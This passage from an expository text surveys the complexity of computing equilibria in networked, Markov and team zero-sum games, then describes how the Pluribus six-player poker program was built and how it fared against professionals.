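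Here too, the average strategies of any low-regret learners approach a Nash equilibrium. A player's expected payoff from a fixed action depends on each neighbour separately, so it does not change if the neighbours' choices are correlated. The players' separate strategies in any coarse correlated equilibrium therefore form a Nash equilibrium. As the example of A, B and C shows, playing an equilibrium strategy still may not protect a player whose opponents choose a different equilibrium.

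Cai and Daskalakis show that two small departures from these conditions make the problem PPAD-complete. In the first, some pairs of players share a common interest while others play zero-sum games. In the second, each pair's game becomes zero-sum only after rescaling one player's rewards, although a single two-player game of this kind is as easy to solve as a zero-sum one.

### Who controls the next state

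In a Markov game, pairwise rewards alone don't guarantee that coarse correlated equilibria yield Nash equilibria, because players can also affect one another through the next state. Kalogiannis and Panageas prove that the guarantee still holds if, in each state, only one player's action affects the next state. That player can differ between states, so the result covers games with alternating moves. An approximate Nash equilibrium can then be computed in polynomial time.

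Kalogiannis and Panageas also give a counterexample in which two players control the next state. In each of two rounds, players 1 and 2 can each grab 1/20. If both grab in the first round, the game moves to a state where each loses 1/2. A passive third player receives the negative of their combined payoff. If a shared coin picks one of them to grab in each round, each averages 1/20, and this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. If each instead flips a separate coin, both grab in the first round a quarter of the time, and each averages −13/160. Either player could earn 0 by never grabbing, so these strategies are not a Nash equilibrium. Kalogiannis and Panageas leave open whether some other method is efficient when several players control the next state.

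Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023), in *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*, found another difficulty in discounted games with no fixed end. If strategies may depend only on the current state, even a coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard to find unless the network is a star, with one central player who plays against each of the others. Two players always form a star, so this result doesn't apply to Shapley's games. If strategies can also depend on the time step, forms of value iteration find an equilibrium in any network.

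### Teams

In a team zero-sum game, all members of one team receive the same payoff and the other team's members receive its negative. If teammates can communicate freely, each team is in effect one player. Brown and Sandholm put the five-a-side video game Dota 2 in this category. In bridge, by contrast, partners cannot show each other their cards.

Suppose two smugglers win if they meet at one of two bridges while a guard watches the other. If they can agree on a bridge by a secret coin toss, they win half the time. If they must choose separately, the highest chance of winning they can guarantee is 1/4, which they get by each tossing a coin. But if they know the guard's probabilities, they can win at least half the time by meeting at the bridge the guard watches less. The max min is therefore 1/4 and the min max is 1/2. The minimax theorem fails because the probability of meeting at a given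 bridge is the product of the smugglers' own probabilities, so the team's payoff is not linear in its joint strategy.

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, completed the following picture in June 2026.

| Teams | Finding a Nash equilibrium | Accuracy at which the problem is hard |
|---|---|---|
| One against one | Polynomial time | None |
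| Two or more against one | CLS-complete | Errors exponentially small in the game's size |
| Two or more against two or more | PPAD-complete | Errors that shrink only as a power of the game's size |

CLS is a subclass of PPAD that includes the problem of finding a point where no small step improves a smooth function. Gradient descent can find such a point to within an error ε in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε, which is fast for an error of 0.01 but impractical for 2^(−50). Similarly, algorithms can find an approximate equilibrium of a game with one adversary in time polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε. Researchers have extended this result to Markov games.

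An equilibrium may still be a poor result for the team, because teammates can be stuck in a combination that neither can improve alone. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) note in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* that finding the team's best equilibrium is NP-hard. They prove that finding any equilibrium is CLS-complete even with only two players against one adversary and pairwise payoffs. In their construction, the adversary forces the two teammates to use the same mixed strategy, which turns the game into a problem already known to be hard.

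The 2026 result shows that computing a Nash equilibrium in a two-against-two game is as hard as in games in general. It also explains an earlier finding by Kalogiannis and others that several natural learning algorithms fail to converge in such games. The result does not cover a fixed error such as 0.01, and it is an open question whether an equilibrium between two small teams can be computed efficiently to that accuracy.

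Computing an equilibrium can be hard even without opponents. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (2026) proves CLS-hardness for networks in which every two neighbours receive the same payoff from their interaction, a case Cai and Daskalakis had left open.

### Pluribus

Despite these results, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em beat leading professionals in 2019. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes the program, Pluribus, which shares much of its approach with its two-player predecessor, Libratus. Pluribus first computed a blueprint strategy by self-play with Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimisation, allowing between 1 and 14 bet sizes at each decision. This took eight days on a 64-core server and cost about $144 in cloud computing.

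Pluribus follows the blueprint in the first betting round and usually searches for a better strategy after that. Libratus searched to the end of the hand, but with six players the hand can continue in too many ways, so Pluribus has to stop early and estimate the value of the positions it has reached.

A search that uses a single estimate per position can choose a bad strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always choosing rock looks fine if the opponent is assumed to play each move equally often. Pluribus instead lets each player choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand: the blueprint, or versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. An unbalanced strategy then scores badly, because an opponent can switch to the option that exploits it. Brown and Sandholm estimate that stopping the search early cut the computing power and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000.

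Pluribus played 10,000 hands in each of two formats. Every human player had won more than $1 million at poker. The win rates are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, after a statistical correction that removes much of the effect of luck.

| Format | Human players | Pluribus's win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus and five humans | 13 professionals, five at a time over 12 days | 48 | 25 |
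| Five copies of Pluribus and one human | Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, 5,000 hands each | 32 | 15 |

A win rate of 48 thousandths of a $100 big blind is $4.80 per hand, which is very high against players of this quality. But it is less than two standard errors above zero, so the true rate could be much lower. Pluribus never changed its strategy, and the professionals knew which player it was, so they could look for patterns. They shared $50,000 according to their results.

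Playing one human against five copies of Pluribus comes close to testing the equilibrium condition. If six copies of Pluribus were in equilibrium, a player who replaced one of them could not expect to make a profit, averaged over all seats. Elias lost 40 thousandths of a big blind per hand and Ferguson lost 25, which is consistent with equilibrium. However, two people playing 5,000 hands each could easily miss a profitable deviation.

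Brown and Sandholm do not claim that Pluribus is near equilibrium. With six players, low regret leads only towards a coarse correlated equilibrium, and nothing at a poker table coordinates the players' choices. The search method also has no safety guarantee, even with two players. Even an exact equilibrium strategy would not be safe if the other five players were following a different equilibrium. In Brown and Sandholm's example, players pick points on a ring and want to be as far from one another as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but players who each choose an equilibrium independently will rarely end up evenly spaced. For six-player poker, Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat strong humans consistently rather than to reach any form of equilibrium.

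They do not explain why self-play worked so well without these guarantees. One possible reason is that most players fold early. Once only two remain, they are competing for a fixed pot, so the game becomes a two-player game with a constant total. Poker's rules also forbid players from working together, and Brown and Sandholm told the professionals not to, so the matches do not show how Pluribus would do against cooperating opponents.
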